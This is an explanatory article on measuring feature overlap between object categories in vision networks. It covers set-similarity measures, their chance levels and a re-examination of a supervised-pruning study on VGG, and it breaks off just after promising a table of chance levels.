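# Do object categories share a core set of features in vision networks? How overlap is measured and what the evidence shows

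## What it means for categories to share features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one category from a fixed list, such as "dog", "tractor" or "ski resort". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. The last list holds one score per category, and the network picks the category with the highest score. The lists in between make up the network's internal description of the picture, and a *feature* is one element of that description. A layer typically has a few hundred or a few thousand features.

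A vision network computes the same features for every picture, but only some of them make much difference to whether it recognises a particular category, such as dogs or boats. It is hard to say whether two categories depend on the same features, partly because "sharing features" can mean at least three things, and two categories can share features in one sense but none in another.

### From picture to embedding

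VGG, a family of networks that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, is a convenient example because its parts are easy to picture and researchers still use it to study feature overlap. A different design, the transformer, has largely taken over in vision since 2021, according to Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*.

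The input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layers are convolutional, meaning they are made of filters. A *filter* is a small grid of weights, 3 by 3 pixels in VGG. The computer lays the grid over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The computer then moves the grid one pixel at a time, repeating the calculation until it has covered the whole picture. The resulting sheet of numbers is the filter's *feature map*, which records where in the picture the pattern occurs. VGG replaces any negative number in the map with zero.

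The first layer has 64 filters and produces 64 maps. The next layer's filters run over those maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. At five points, a pooling step halves the maps' width and height by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, while the number of filters per layer grows to 512. The network learns these patterns through training, which adjusts the weights over some 1.3 million labelled photographs to reduce the number of wrong answers. Li and colleagues note that first-layer filters often come to respond to edges at a particular angle or to contrasting colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

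A *unit* is a single computing element of a layer. In a convolutional layer, the word usually means one filter together with its map. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) show what a unit responds to by marking its activation region, which is the part of a picture where the unit's output is above a threshold. They set the threshold for each unit so that its output exceeds it at only 1% of positions across all pictures. For one unit in their network, the region covers people's heads.

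After the last pooling step VGG has 512 maps of 7 by 7 numbers. It feeds all of these into two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. A fully connected unit has no map. It computes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, which gives a single number for the whole picture. (Many later networks skip this stage and simply average each map into one number. The average discards the positions, and Chew and Wang (2026) argue in *Deep Attention Reweighting* that it can blend an object and its background into the same feature.)

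The second of VGG's two fully connected layers is the *penultimate layer*, the last one before the scores. Its output for a picture, called the picture's *embedding*, is a list of 4,096 numbers, each zero or higher. Photographs of a dog and a boat produce different embeddings, and similar pictures tend to produce similar ones. Researchers often study this layer because it is closest to the network's answer and combines conceptual with perceptual information. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) give this reason for choosing it in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*.

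VGG's last layer computes a score for each of 1,000 categories from the same 4,096 features. For each category, it multiplies every feature's value by that category's weight for the feature and adds up the products. Every category therefore uses all 4,096 features, so in a trivial sense the categories share them all. A more informative measure of overlap requires a rule for deciding which features count.

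### Sets of features for one category

A *category-specific set* is the set of features that a stated procedure selects as important for one category. The definition includes the procedure because a network's features are not labeled by category, and reasonable procedures can select different features for the same category, such as dogs.

To find the units that matter most for recognizing ski resorts, Bau and colleagues set one unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network alone, and measure how much worse the network becomes at telling ski resorts from all other scenes. They do this for each of the 512 units in a layer and rank the units by the drop in performance. The top four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

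Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, select features using human similarity ratings rather than classification accuracy. For many pairs of animal photographs, people rate how similar the two animals look on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers compute the similarity of the same pairs from VGG's embeddings and look for a subset of the 4,096 features that brings the computed similarities closer to the ratings. This method is called *supervised pruning*, and the features it keeps are the set for animals.

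These two procedures are likely to pick different features. A feature that gives the same high reading for every dog and zero for everything else is ideal for telling dogs from boats, but nearly useless for working out which two dogs look most alike. A removal test would probably include it in the set for dogs and a similarity test would probably leave it out, and both results would be valid.

The measured overlap also depends on what counts as an element. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) select a set of connections between components of a vision transformer that is enough to preserve the recognition of one class. This set is called a *circuit* for that class. One component can send its output along several connections, so two classes may share a component but no connections. Counting components would then show an overlap that counting connections would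 not. Other researchers count the latents of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active elements (latents) from a large dictionary.

The meaning of an overlap figure also depends on the size of the feature sets, which some procedures fix in advance and others let the data determine, and on the breadth of the categories, which range from "animals" to a single breed of dog. A statement that dogs and boats share a fifth of their features is incomplete without these details.

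### Three claims about sharing

Suppose a toy network has ten features and four categories, and some procedure has picked two features for each category. The table shows three possible outcomes, with each feature identified by a number.

| Category | Common core | Shared pool | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Ducks | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Boats | 1, 4 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
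| Cars | 1, 5 | 4, 1 | 7, 8 |

A *common core* consists of features that appear in the sets of all or nearly all categories. In the toy network, the core is feature 1, which might respond to any solid object that stands out from its surroundings. Each category adds one feature of its own. Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) tested for a core in word embeddings in *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*. They used human ratings for eight categories to prune the embeddings, then calculated each feature's *recurrence count*, the number of the eight sets in which it survived. Bavaresco and colleagues later applied the same test to images, reasoning that a core would point to some meaning common to different categories.

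A *shared pool* is a limited set of features, each used by several categories but not necessarily by all of them. In the toy network, feature 1 could respond to pavement (cars and dogs), feature 2 to eyes (dogs and ducks), feature 3 to water (ducks and boats) and feature 4 to windows (boats and cars). No feature is common to all four categories, so there is no core, and dogs and boats share no features. A shared pool needs few features because the combination of features identifies the category. Four features allow six different pairs, so the toy network could take on two more categories without a new feature. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) builds classifiers on this principle, typically with 50 features for 200 bird species and five features per species. Fifty features allow about 2.1 million different sets of five.

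In the last column no feature appears twice, so any count of overlap would be zero, but the categories may still have a great deal in common. Suppose that feature 3 always equals feature 1 plus feature 2, and that feature 4 always equals feature 1 plus twice feature 2. Subtracting feature 3 from feature 4 then gives feature 2, and subtracting feature 2 from feature 3 gives feature 1. The sets for ducks and dogs therefore carry exactly the same information in different forms. If features 5 to 8 are also mixtures of features 1 and 2, in other proportions, the same is true of all four categories.

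Each picture is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and the directions of variation that a set of features captures are its *subspace*. The four sets in the last column capture the same subspace, a flat plane. Real cases are rarely this exact, and two sets may capture subspaces that only partly overlap. But Bavaresco and colleagues warn that vision networks spread information redundantly over their features, so different feature sets can describe the same representation. Similarly, *Convergent Learning* (2015) reported subspaces common to several separately trained networks whose individual units did not match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar for sparse autoencoder latents that change from one training run to the next.

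Finding that no feature appears in every set rules out a common core, but it does not show whether the network relies mostly on a small pool of features, and it is little evidence of whether the sets carry the same information. Conversely, identical sets can have quite different patterns of activity. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that two categories could select the same four features, with the first two running high for one category and the last two for the other.

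The phrase "core features" has two related uses that don't concern overlap between categories. Chew and Wang use it for features of the object itself, such as those of a bird rather than the water behind it. Other researchers look for features common to many different networks, which Mahner and colleagues call universal.

### What depends on the answer

Shared features can make a classifier's decisions easier to explain. If a classifier has a feature that responds only to Rottweilers, "the Rottweiler feature was active" is a poor explanation of why it predicted "Rottweiler", since it only restates the prediction. Norrenbrock and colleagues make this criticism of earlier classifiers and prefer features that several classes use, because these allow comparison. In their own classifier, the descriptions of Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in the head. This argument supports sharing features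 among several classes, but not among all of them. In their type of classifier, a class either uses a feature or does not, and its score is the unweighted sum of the features it uses. A feature that every class used would add the same amount to every score, so it could not affect which class scored higher. In an ordinary network such a feature can still help, because each class gives it a different weight, but then the explanation has to include the weights.

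*Unlearning* tries to remove the influence of certain training examples from a trained network without retraining it from scratch, for instance because the law requires their deletion. One crude method repeatedly adjusts the weights to increase the network's error on the unwanted examples. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) analyzes how this affects other predictions in the simplest case, a linear model with one deleted example. Each adjustment shifts the weights in proportion to the deleted example's feature values. The prediction for another picture therefore changes in proportion to the inner product of the two pictures, which is found by multiplying their values feature by feature and adding the results. The extra squared error grows roughly with the square of the inner product. If feature values are never negative, two pictures with no active feature in common have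 an inner product of zero, so to a first approximation, unlearning one doesn't affect the prediction for the other. When Dolgova and Stich made a network unlearn the handwritten digit 9, the digits closest to 9 in its internal representation lost the most accuracy, compared with a network that had never seen a 9.

The most direct test of whether feature sharing causes collateral damage in unlearning was done on language models. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles, varying how strongly the training confined biology to a reserved part of the model, and then made all six unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the best-separated biology suffered about a quarter as much damage to other subjects under two unlearning methods, but only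 somewhat less under a third. The researchers acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models, and the figure may not carry over to vision.

If all categories in a vision network depended on a common core, deleting any one category would put all the others at risk. If they drew on a shared pool instead, the harm should fall mainly on categories that use the same features as the deleted one. An average over hundreds of classes could easily hide this harm, which is a reason for caution about results such as that of Bau and colleagues. They nearly eliminated recognition of ski resorts by silencing 20 units, while average accuracy over all scenes hardly changed. If categories share information, someone could silence every feature in the set for dogs without harming recognition of ducks, yet the duck features could still contain everything the network would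 need to recognise dogs again.

The third use is in psychology, where researchers treat vision networks as models of how people represent objects. They usually compute the similarity of two pictures from all the features at once, using the same formula for animals as for furniture. But people may well judge animals by one set of properties and furniture by another. If categories share a large enough core of features, a single selection of features might work for all of them; otherwise each category needs its own, as Bavaresco and colleagues propose. They also caution against matching single features to single human concepts. One unit's activity can equal a weighted sum of other units' activity, so there is no uniquely correct list of features to match. Pruning may also keep a feature that responds to grass, merely because the animals that people judged similar were standing on grass.

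## How overlap between feature sets is measured

Suppose a network has 100 features, and some procedure selects 20 of them for dogs and 30 for ducks, with nine in both sets. That overlap means little by itself, because two sets of these sizes chosen at random would share about six features, and two sets selected for dogs from different photographs might share only twelve.

Most of the tools for such comparisons come from research on *feature selection*, which looks for the few useful measurements among many, such as the genes that best predict a disease. A slightly different sample of patients might give a different list of genes, so researchers compare lists from several samples and call the agreement between them *stability*. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 ways of calculating it. The same calculations work for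 lists of features for different categories, but low agreement may then also mean that the categories depend on different features.

### Comparing two sets

Let a and b be the sizes of the two sets, r the number of features they share, and N the number of features in the network.

| Measure | Formula | Dogs and ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 2r / (a + b) | 18/50 = 0.36 |
| Jaccard index | r / (a + b − r) | 9/41 = 0.22 |
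| Overlap coefficient | r / (size of the smaller set) | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| One-sided ratio, from dogs | r / a | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| One-sided ratio, from ducks | r / b | 9/30 = 0.30 |

The Dice coefficient divides the number of shared features by the average size of the two sets. The Jaccard index divides it by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. Each can be calculated from the other, using J = D/(2 − D) and D = 2J/(1 + J), so both rank pairs of sets in the same order. The Jaccard index is lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. A Jaccard index of 0.22 in one study and a Dice coefficient of 0.36 in another therefore represent the same degree of overlap.

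The one-sided ratio is the share of one set that also lies in the other, so its value depends on which set is the denominator. He and Yu (2010), in *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery*, list ten measures for pairs of sets and note that Dice is the harmonic mean of the two one-sided ratios. Sometimes only one direction is of interest. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, select the most important 10% of a language model's parts separately for each of 1,000 prompts, then build a set for the whole task from the parts that recur in enough of the prompts. They measure the share of a single prompt's set that the task set covers, which shows how well the task set describes what happens on one prompt.

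Dice and Jaccard cannot reach 1 when the two sets differ in size. If all 20 dog features were among the 30 duck features, the overlap coefficient would be 1, but Dice would be 0.8 and Jaccard 0.67. The overlap coefficient is therefore well suited to testing whether one set contains the other. However, it can be high just because one set is large, since a set of 90 features out of 100 is likely to contain most of any small set.

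### The chance level

If someone draws the 30 duck features at random, each has a 20 in 100 chance of being one of the dog features. On average the sets then share 30 × 20/100 = 6 features, or ab/N in general. Putting this number into the Dice formula gives the chance level for Dice:

expected Dice = 2ab / (N(a + b)) = 1,200/5,000 = 0.24

For two sets of the same size k, this simplifies to k/N, the fraction of features selected. A procedure that randomly selects half of all features for each category will therefore produce a Dice coefficient of about 0.5 between any two categories. In the example, random selection would give an overlap coefficient of 0.30 and a Jaccard index of about 0.14.

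Random sets do not share exactly six features every time. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, describes the draw as taking balls from an urn. Colour the features in the first set black and the rest white, draw the second set without putting any ball back, and count the black ones. The count follows the *hypergeometric distribution*:

P(r) = C(a, r) × C(N − a, b − r) / C(N, b)

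Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The variance of the count is ab(N − a)(N − b) / (N²(N − 1)). For dogs and ducks it is 3.4, so the standard deviation is 1.8. Nine shared features are 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and random sets would share nine or more about 9% of the time. The Dice coefficient here is 1.5 times the chance level, but this is only weak evidence that the two categories share more features than random sets would.

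If all these counts are ten times larger, with 1,000 features, sets of 200 and 300, and 90 in common, Dice is still 0.36 and its chance level is still 0.24. But the number shared by chance has a standard deviation of only 5.8, so 90 is more than five standard deviations above the expected 60. In a layer with 4,096 features, even a small departure from chance will usually be statistically significant, so the size of the departure is more informative than a significance test.

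This calculation assumes that every feature is equally likely to enter a set. In practice, some features are active in nearly every picture or vary much more than others, and a selection procedure may favour them whatever the category. Suppose that 20 of the 100 features are of this kind, and that each set takes half its members from them but is otherwise random. The sets for dogs and ducks would then share, on average, 10 × 15/20 features from these 20 and 10 × 15/80 from the other 80, or about 9.4 in total, which is more than the nine in the example.

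Li and Subramani found such a preference in language models. In one model, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the parts but up to 41% of the parts selected for a task. When they disable a task's parts, they compare the damage with that from disabling random sets with the same mix of part types. Random sets matched this way would also give a fairer chance level for overlap.

### Overlap among many sets

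Eight categories form 28 pairs, and most researchers average the overlap across all of them. The recurrence count is the number of category-specific sets that contain a given feature, which the average does not show.

The chance level for the recurrence count comes from what Nogueira and colleagues call the null model, in which every set keeps its actual size and all sets of that size are equally likely. If set i contains a fraction pᵢ of the features, then each feature has probability pᵢ of being in it, independently of the other sets. The recurrence count therefore follows a *Poisson-binomial distribution*, like the number of heads from flipping several coins with different biases. Its average is the sum of the pᵢ, and the probability that a feature is in every set is their product.

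If three sets contain 10, 20 and 50 of 100 features, the expected number of features in all three is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. The same method gives 14 features in exactly two sets, 49 in exactly one and 36 in none. Using the actual set sizes matters because, if all three sets had the average size, the expected number in all three would be 1.9.

The product shrinks quickly as sets are added, which makes an empty intersection hard to interpret. The next table shows three imaginary networks, each with 100 features and eight categories that use 20 features each. In the first, every set is random. In the second, each set is a random half of the same 40 features. In the third, all eight categories share ten features, and each has ten more that no other category uses.

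| Expected number of features | Random sets | Pool of 40 | Core of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In no set | 16.8 | 60.2 | 10 |
| In 1 to 3 sets | 77.6 | 14.4 | 80 |
| In 4 to 7 sets | 5.6 | 25.3 | 0 |
| In all 8 sets | 0.0003 | 0.16 | 10 |
| Average Dice between two sets | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second network shares features heavily, with 60 features that no category uses and 25 that four to seven categories use. Yet about 85% of the time, no feature is in all eight sets, so the intersection is empty, just as in the random network. The average Dice coefficient shows that the second network is far from random but doesn't distinguish it from the third, whereas the full list of recurrence counts distinguishes all three.

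Large sets, by contrast, can share several features by chance. If each of five categories keeps 60 of the same 100 features at random, about eight features will be in all five sets. Bavaresco and colleagues searched for a core among pruned sets, so the chance level for their search needs to be calculated from the actual sizes of those sets.

### Chance-corrected measures

Kuncheva's index puts the chance level at zero and perfect agreement at one:

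(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

For two sets of k features each, drawn from N features and sharing r of them, the maximum overlap is k and the expected overlap is k²/N, so the index equals (rN − k²) / (k(N − k)). Kuncheva derived it from three requirements. First, for fixed k and N, the index must rise with the number of shared features. Second, its bounds must not depend on k or N, and it must reach the upper bound when the sets are identical. Third, random sets must have the same average score whatever their size, a requirement that Dice and Jaccard do not meet.

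Kuncheva illustrates the index with two rankings of the same ten features. The overlap between the two sets of top-ranked features depends on how many features one takes from each ranking.

| Features taken from each ranking | Shared | Dice | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.89 | −0.11 |

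If two sets each contain nine of the same ten features, they must share at least eight. The last row therefore shows the lowest possible overlap for sets of this size, even though its Dice coefficient is the highest in the table.

The index requires sets of equal size, but many procedures produce sets of different sizes. One extension, from *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020), uses ab/N for the expected overlap and the square root of ab for the maximum. For dogs and ducks this gives (9 − 6)/(24.5 − 6) = 0.16. Bommert and Rahnenführer want only identical sets to score 1. If the maximum were the size of the smaller set, which the overlap can never exceed, a set of five features inside a set of 50 would also score 1.

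Nogueira and colleagues take a different approach to measuring overlap among two or more sets of any size, starting from five requirements. The measure must work for any collection of sets, including sets of unequal size, and it must fall as the choice of features becomes more variable. It must have fixed bounds and reach its maximum if and only if all the sets are identical. Random selection must always give the same expected score, which they set to zero. None of the 15 existing measures met all five requirements. Dice and Jaccard failed only the requirement on random selection. Some of the measures that correct for chance failed other requirements, and two measures gave a perfect score even when half of the sets lacked a feature that the other half contained.

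Their own measure looks at one feature at a time. If a feature is in a fraction p of the M sets, the variance of its selection is p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1). This is zero for a feature that is in all the sets or in none, and largest for one that is in half of them. The measure is one minus the average variance over all features, divided by the variance that random selection would produce:

stability = 1 − (average variance) / (q(1 − q))

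Here q is the average set size divided by N. For dogs and ducks, 32 features are in only one of the two sets, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the average variance over all 100 features is 0.16. The average set size is 25, so q(1 − q) is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the stability is 1 − 0.16/0.1875, or about 0.15.

When all sets have the same size, the result equals Kuncheva's index averaged over all pairs. If we treat each set as a rater who marks every feature "in" or "out", the result also equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between people who sort the same items into categories. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a rough scale from research on rater agreement, where values below 0.4 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

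The correction for chance uses the average set size, so it is slightly off when the sizes differ. For sets of 20 and 30, it gives an expected overlap of 6.25 instead of 6, so random sets of these sizes would score −0.01 on average. The error shrinks as the number of sets grows. A bigger limitation here is that the measure depends only on the average overlap between pairs and the average set size, so the pool of 40 and the core of ten in the earlier table both score 0.375.

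Nogueira and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, based on the assumption that the feature sets are independent results of one random process. This assumption is reasonable for repeated runs on fresh samples of data, but harder to defend for categories that a researcher picked by hand, especially if some are closely related, such as three breeds of dog.

### Different features that respond alike

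All the measures so far treat two features as either the same or different. But a network may have two features that respond almost identically to every picture, and a procedure that needs only one may select the first for dogs and the second for ducks. Bommert and Rahnenführer study this problem in an artificial case with seven features, where three are near-copies of each other and the other four form two pairs of near-copies. If the set for dogs contains one feature from each group and the set for ducks contains a different one from each, the sets share no features and Kuncheva's index is −0.75, even though they carry nearly the same signals.

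The measure that Bommert and Rahnenführer recommend also counts such substitutes. It sets aside the features that the two sets share, then counts the remaining dog features that have a close match among the remaining duck features. A close match is a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative. It does the same for the remaining duck features, adds the smaller of the two counts to r, and corrects the total for chance. In the seven-feature case, the total is three out of a possible three, and the score rises from −0.75 to 1.

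Taking the smaller count prevents one feature from counting as a match for many. If one set contains a single edge detector and the other contains ten near-copies of it, the counts of matched features are 1 and 10. An earlier type of measure averages these counts to get 5.5, which equals the average size of the two sets, so the score is perfect. Using the smaller count, 1, keeps the score well below the maximum.

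Random sets also contain features that can substitute for each other, so the overlap expected by chance rises too. This chance level has no general formula because it depends on which features correlate. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it from 10,000 pairs of random sets. When they compared all possible pairs of sets in the seven-feature case, the adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted one. The results differed much less on four real data sets, where fewer features were near-copies.

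*On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) extends the Nogueira measure to account for correlation between features. *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* instead matches features by what they contribute to a model's predictions, which depends on more than their correlation.

In a vision network, the correlation between two features also depends on the pictures used to measure it. A feature for fur and a feature for ears may rise and fall together over photographs of animals and furniture, but vary separately over photographs of dogs. Researchers who count correlated features as substitutes for each other therefore have to state which pictures they used to find them.

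Matching features one to one can also miss shared information. In the toy network described earlier, the duck features (3 and 4) are mixtures of the dog features (1 and 2) and carry the same information. If the dog features vary equally and independently, the closest match, between features 2 and 4, has a correlation of 0.89, which is just under the threshold, so the adjusted measure counts none of this overlap. Bommert and Rahnenführer acknowledge that no existing stability measure detects equivalent sets of this kind. Detecting them requires comparing subspaces.

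### The reliability ceiling

Overlap between categories can also be low because the selection procedure is unreliable. Researchers can test this by running the procedure twice for the same category on different data. The overlap between the two results is the *reliability ceiling*, since feature sets for different categories are unlikely to overlap more than two sets selected for the same category.

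Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. The Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.6 to 0.8 (0.75 to 0.89 as a Dice coefficient). Two circuits for different classes with a Jaccard index of 0.6 would therefore be about as similar as some pairs of circuits for a single class.

The ceiling can change how a result looks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in language models, using a simple copying task. A prompt contains a series of words and later repeats the first few, and the model has to supply the next word in the series. The researchers made prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a fifth condition that mixes the bands. They extracted a circuit three times for each condition, with newly drawn words each time.

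Circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.76 in the smallest of the five models and 0.37 in the largest. This drop doesn't by itself show that the larger model handles rare and common words more differently, because the index for circuits from the *same* band also fell, from 0.80 to 0.39. The overlap expected by chance differs as well. Circuits contain about 31% of the smallest model's connections and 3% of the largest's, so random circuits would have Jaccard indices of roughly 0.18 and 0.01. If 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is the overlap between circuits for the same band, different bands score about 95% in both models.

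The remaining gap is small but statistically significant, so word frequency affects which connections the procedure selects, but it seems to have little effect on how the model copies. When Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one band to those common to all conditions, the accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band.

A low ceiling can have at least two causes. One is too little data, which leaves chance to decide which of several similarly useful features the procedure selects. More data or more careful measurement then helps. Kuncheva selected features for recognising spam e-mail ten times, and the runs agreed better when each candidate set's score was an average of 100 evaluations instead of ten. The other cause is that several features are interchangeable, in which case more data may not settle the choice. Żukowska and colleagues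 favour this explanation for their circuits. In either case, the ceiling is the right comparison for overlap between categories, provided that both are measured with the same number of pictures and feature sets of the same size. Splitting one category's pictures in half and comparing the features selected from each half makes the ceiling look too low, because each half has less data than the full set.

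Unreliable selection is especially harmful when searching for a common core. Suppose ten features matter for all eight categories, and the procedure has an independent 80% chance of finding each feature in each category. The probability that it finds a given feature in all eight categories is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so on average fewer than two of the ten would appear in all eight sets.

### Where to draw the line

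Many procedures rank features, and the researcher forms a set by keeping the top k. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, object that this gives the first and last features in the set equal importance. They propose a measure that penalises disagreements near the top of the ranking more heavily. A simpler safeguard is to report overlap for several values of k. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) trains separate subnetworks for different kinds of data and calculates the Jaccard index between the subnetworks at several levels of pruning, for the whole network and for each layer.

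The number of parts selected and the size of each part both affect measured overlap, and can change the conclusion. In Li and Subramani's study, the set for a task consists of the parts that recur in at least half of the prompts. This task set covers 88.6% of a typical prompt's set when the top 10% of parts are selected for each prompt, and 98% when the top 30% are selected. Part of the increase is due to chance, because larger sets overlap more even if they are random. The size of the parts has a larger effect. When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons instead of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, coverage at the 10% setting fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

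Overlap figures from different selection methods are not comparable, even for the same model. Li and Subramani used two methods to estimate which parts of a model matter for a task. The sets that the two methods selected for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between sets that the first method selected for two different tasks. If one study used the first method for dogs and another used the second method for ducks, the overlap between their sets would mostly reflect the difference in method.

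Identifying a core requires a second cut-off, the number of sets a feature must appear in to count. When Li and Subramani built task sets from the parts that recur in at least 85% of the prompts, these covered on average 60.8% of a prompt's set. Requiring a part to recur in every prompt reduced this to 38.5%. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, only 15% of the connections that appear in any circuit appear in circuits for all five conditions. Across their models, these universal connections alone recover between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections that most conditions share recover at least 99% in every model but the smallest, so requiring a connection to appear in all five leaves out much of what the conditions have in common.

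A looser cut-off lets in more features by chance, but the recurrence distribution shows how many to expect. In the example with ten core features and an 80% detection rate, about eight core features would appear in at least six of the eight sets. If each set contained 20 of 100 features chosen at random, an average of 0.12 features would appear that often.

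## Feature sets chosen with human similarity judgments

Bavaresco and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether object categories share a common core of features in a vision network. They applied supervised pruning to the 4,096 units of VGG's penultimate layer, separately for each of several broad categories. They found no common core, and a check of their figures supports this. The check does not support their other conclusion, that the sets of units kept for each category overlap more than chance predicts. Fruits and vegetables share far more units than chance predicts, but most other pairs of categories do not.

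### How supervised pruning works

The photographs and ratings come from an earlier psychology study by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths. The study used six sets of 120 photographs: animals, transportation, fruits, furniture, vegetables, and a mixed set with pictures of all these kinds plus others such as faces and outdoor scenes. People rated the similarity of all 7,140 pairs within each set, but did not rate pairs from different sets.

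To select the units for animals, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They pass the 120 animal pictures through the network and record the 4,096 numbers it produces for each.
2. For every pair of pictures, they calculate the correlation between the two lists of numbers. This is how similar the two pictures are to the network.
3. They measure how well these 7,140 similarities match the human ratings. The measure of fit is R², the squared correlation between the two.
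4. They remove one unit, repeat steps 2 and 3, and note how much the fit drops. They then put the unit back and do the same for each of the others. The drop is the unit's score, and a negative score means that the fit is better without the unit.
5. They rank the units by score. Starting with none, they add the units back one at a time from the top of the ranking and recalculate the fit after each addition.
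6. They keep the set that gave the best fit.

For animals, the fit to human similarity judgments peaked at 869 units, about a fifth of the layer. Pruning only selects which units to include in the comparison and does not change the units it keeps.

Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs* (2023). They suggested that it works because people comparing two fruits rely mainly on properties that vary among fruits. Pruning will therefore tend to drop units that only separate fruits from everything else.

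The test can therefore find only core units that track something that varies within every category and that people consider when comparing objects, perhaps colour or overall shape. A unit that responded equally to every solid object would probably appear in none of the sets, even if the network constantly used it to recognise objects.

### Does pruning find anything real?

Searching 4,096 units for the best fit to one set of ratings will improve the fit to those ratings even if the search only picks up noise. Bavaresco and colleagues did not test their feature sets on ratings that were not used for pruning, because Tarigopula and colleagues had already done so with the same six sets of pictures. Tarigopula and colleagues selected units using 96 of the 120 pictures in each set, measured the fit on the other 24, and repeated this until every picture had been in the test group once.

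| | Animals | Transportation | Fruits | Furniture | Mixed set | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² with all units | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| R² with selected units | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average number selected | 807 | 647 | 563 | 557 | 830 | 605 |

The selected units predicted the ratings of new pictures better than the whole layer did in all six sets, although the gain for transportation was small. The number of units selected was less stable, with a standard deviation of 190 across the five rounds for vegetables.

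In a second test, the benefit of selecting units carried over to new pictures and new raters. The test used two collections of 144 pictures from the same 48 categories, each rated by a different group of people. Units selected on one collection modestly raised R² on the other, from 0.25 to 0.29 in one direction and from 0.22 to 0.25 in the other.

Tarigopula and colleagues also had the network classify 50,000 photographs from its full list of 1,000 categories, using only the units in one of the six sets at a time. It got 56% to 66% right, compared with 74.5% for the full network. So a set selected for furniture still contains most of what the network needs to recognise dogs and boats. The sets do bias the network's answers towards their own category, though. When the picture did not show an animal and the right answer was not among the network's top five, the full network answered with an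 animal 5% of the time, and the network pruned for animals did so 30% of the time.

One discrepancy between the two studies is unexplained. With all units, Bavaresco and colleagues report an R² of 0.34 for animals and 0.10 for vegetables, far below the 0.61 and 0.32 in the table. The square roots of their six figures are all within 0.05 of the earlier ones, so they may have squared the correlation an extra time. That would not affect the overlap results, because squaring positive numbers does not change which set fits best.

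### The reported overlap

Bavaresco and colleagues pruned once for each set of pictures, using all the ratings. They selected 869 units for animals, 743 for transportation, 626 for fruits, 703 for furniture, 543 for vegetables and 928 for the mixed set. The Dice coefficient was highest for fruits and vegetables, at 0.28. For the other pairs among the five named categories, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.20.

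They estimate that independent random sets would give coefficients of 0.04 to 0.1, and conclude that every pair overlaps more than chance. They attribute this largely to about 1,500 units, 37% of the layer, that pruning never selected for any category. Excluding the same units every time leaves a smaller pool to draw the sets from, which increases their overlap.

The researchers looked for a core by counting how many of the five category sets each unit appeared in. They left out the mixed set because it overlapped with the others. One unit appeared in all five sets, 25 in four, 172 in three, 713 in two and 1,622 in one. Because only one unit was common to all five, they concluded that the evidence does not support a core.

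### Checking the figures against chance

Expected Dice is 2ab/(N(a + b)), where a and b are the set sizes and N is the size of the layer. The paper gives all of these values. For fruits and vegetables, expected Dice is 2 × 626 × 543 / (4,096 × 1,169), or 0.14. The chance levels in this table were calculated from the published set sizes and do not appear in the paper.

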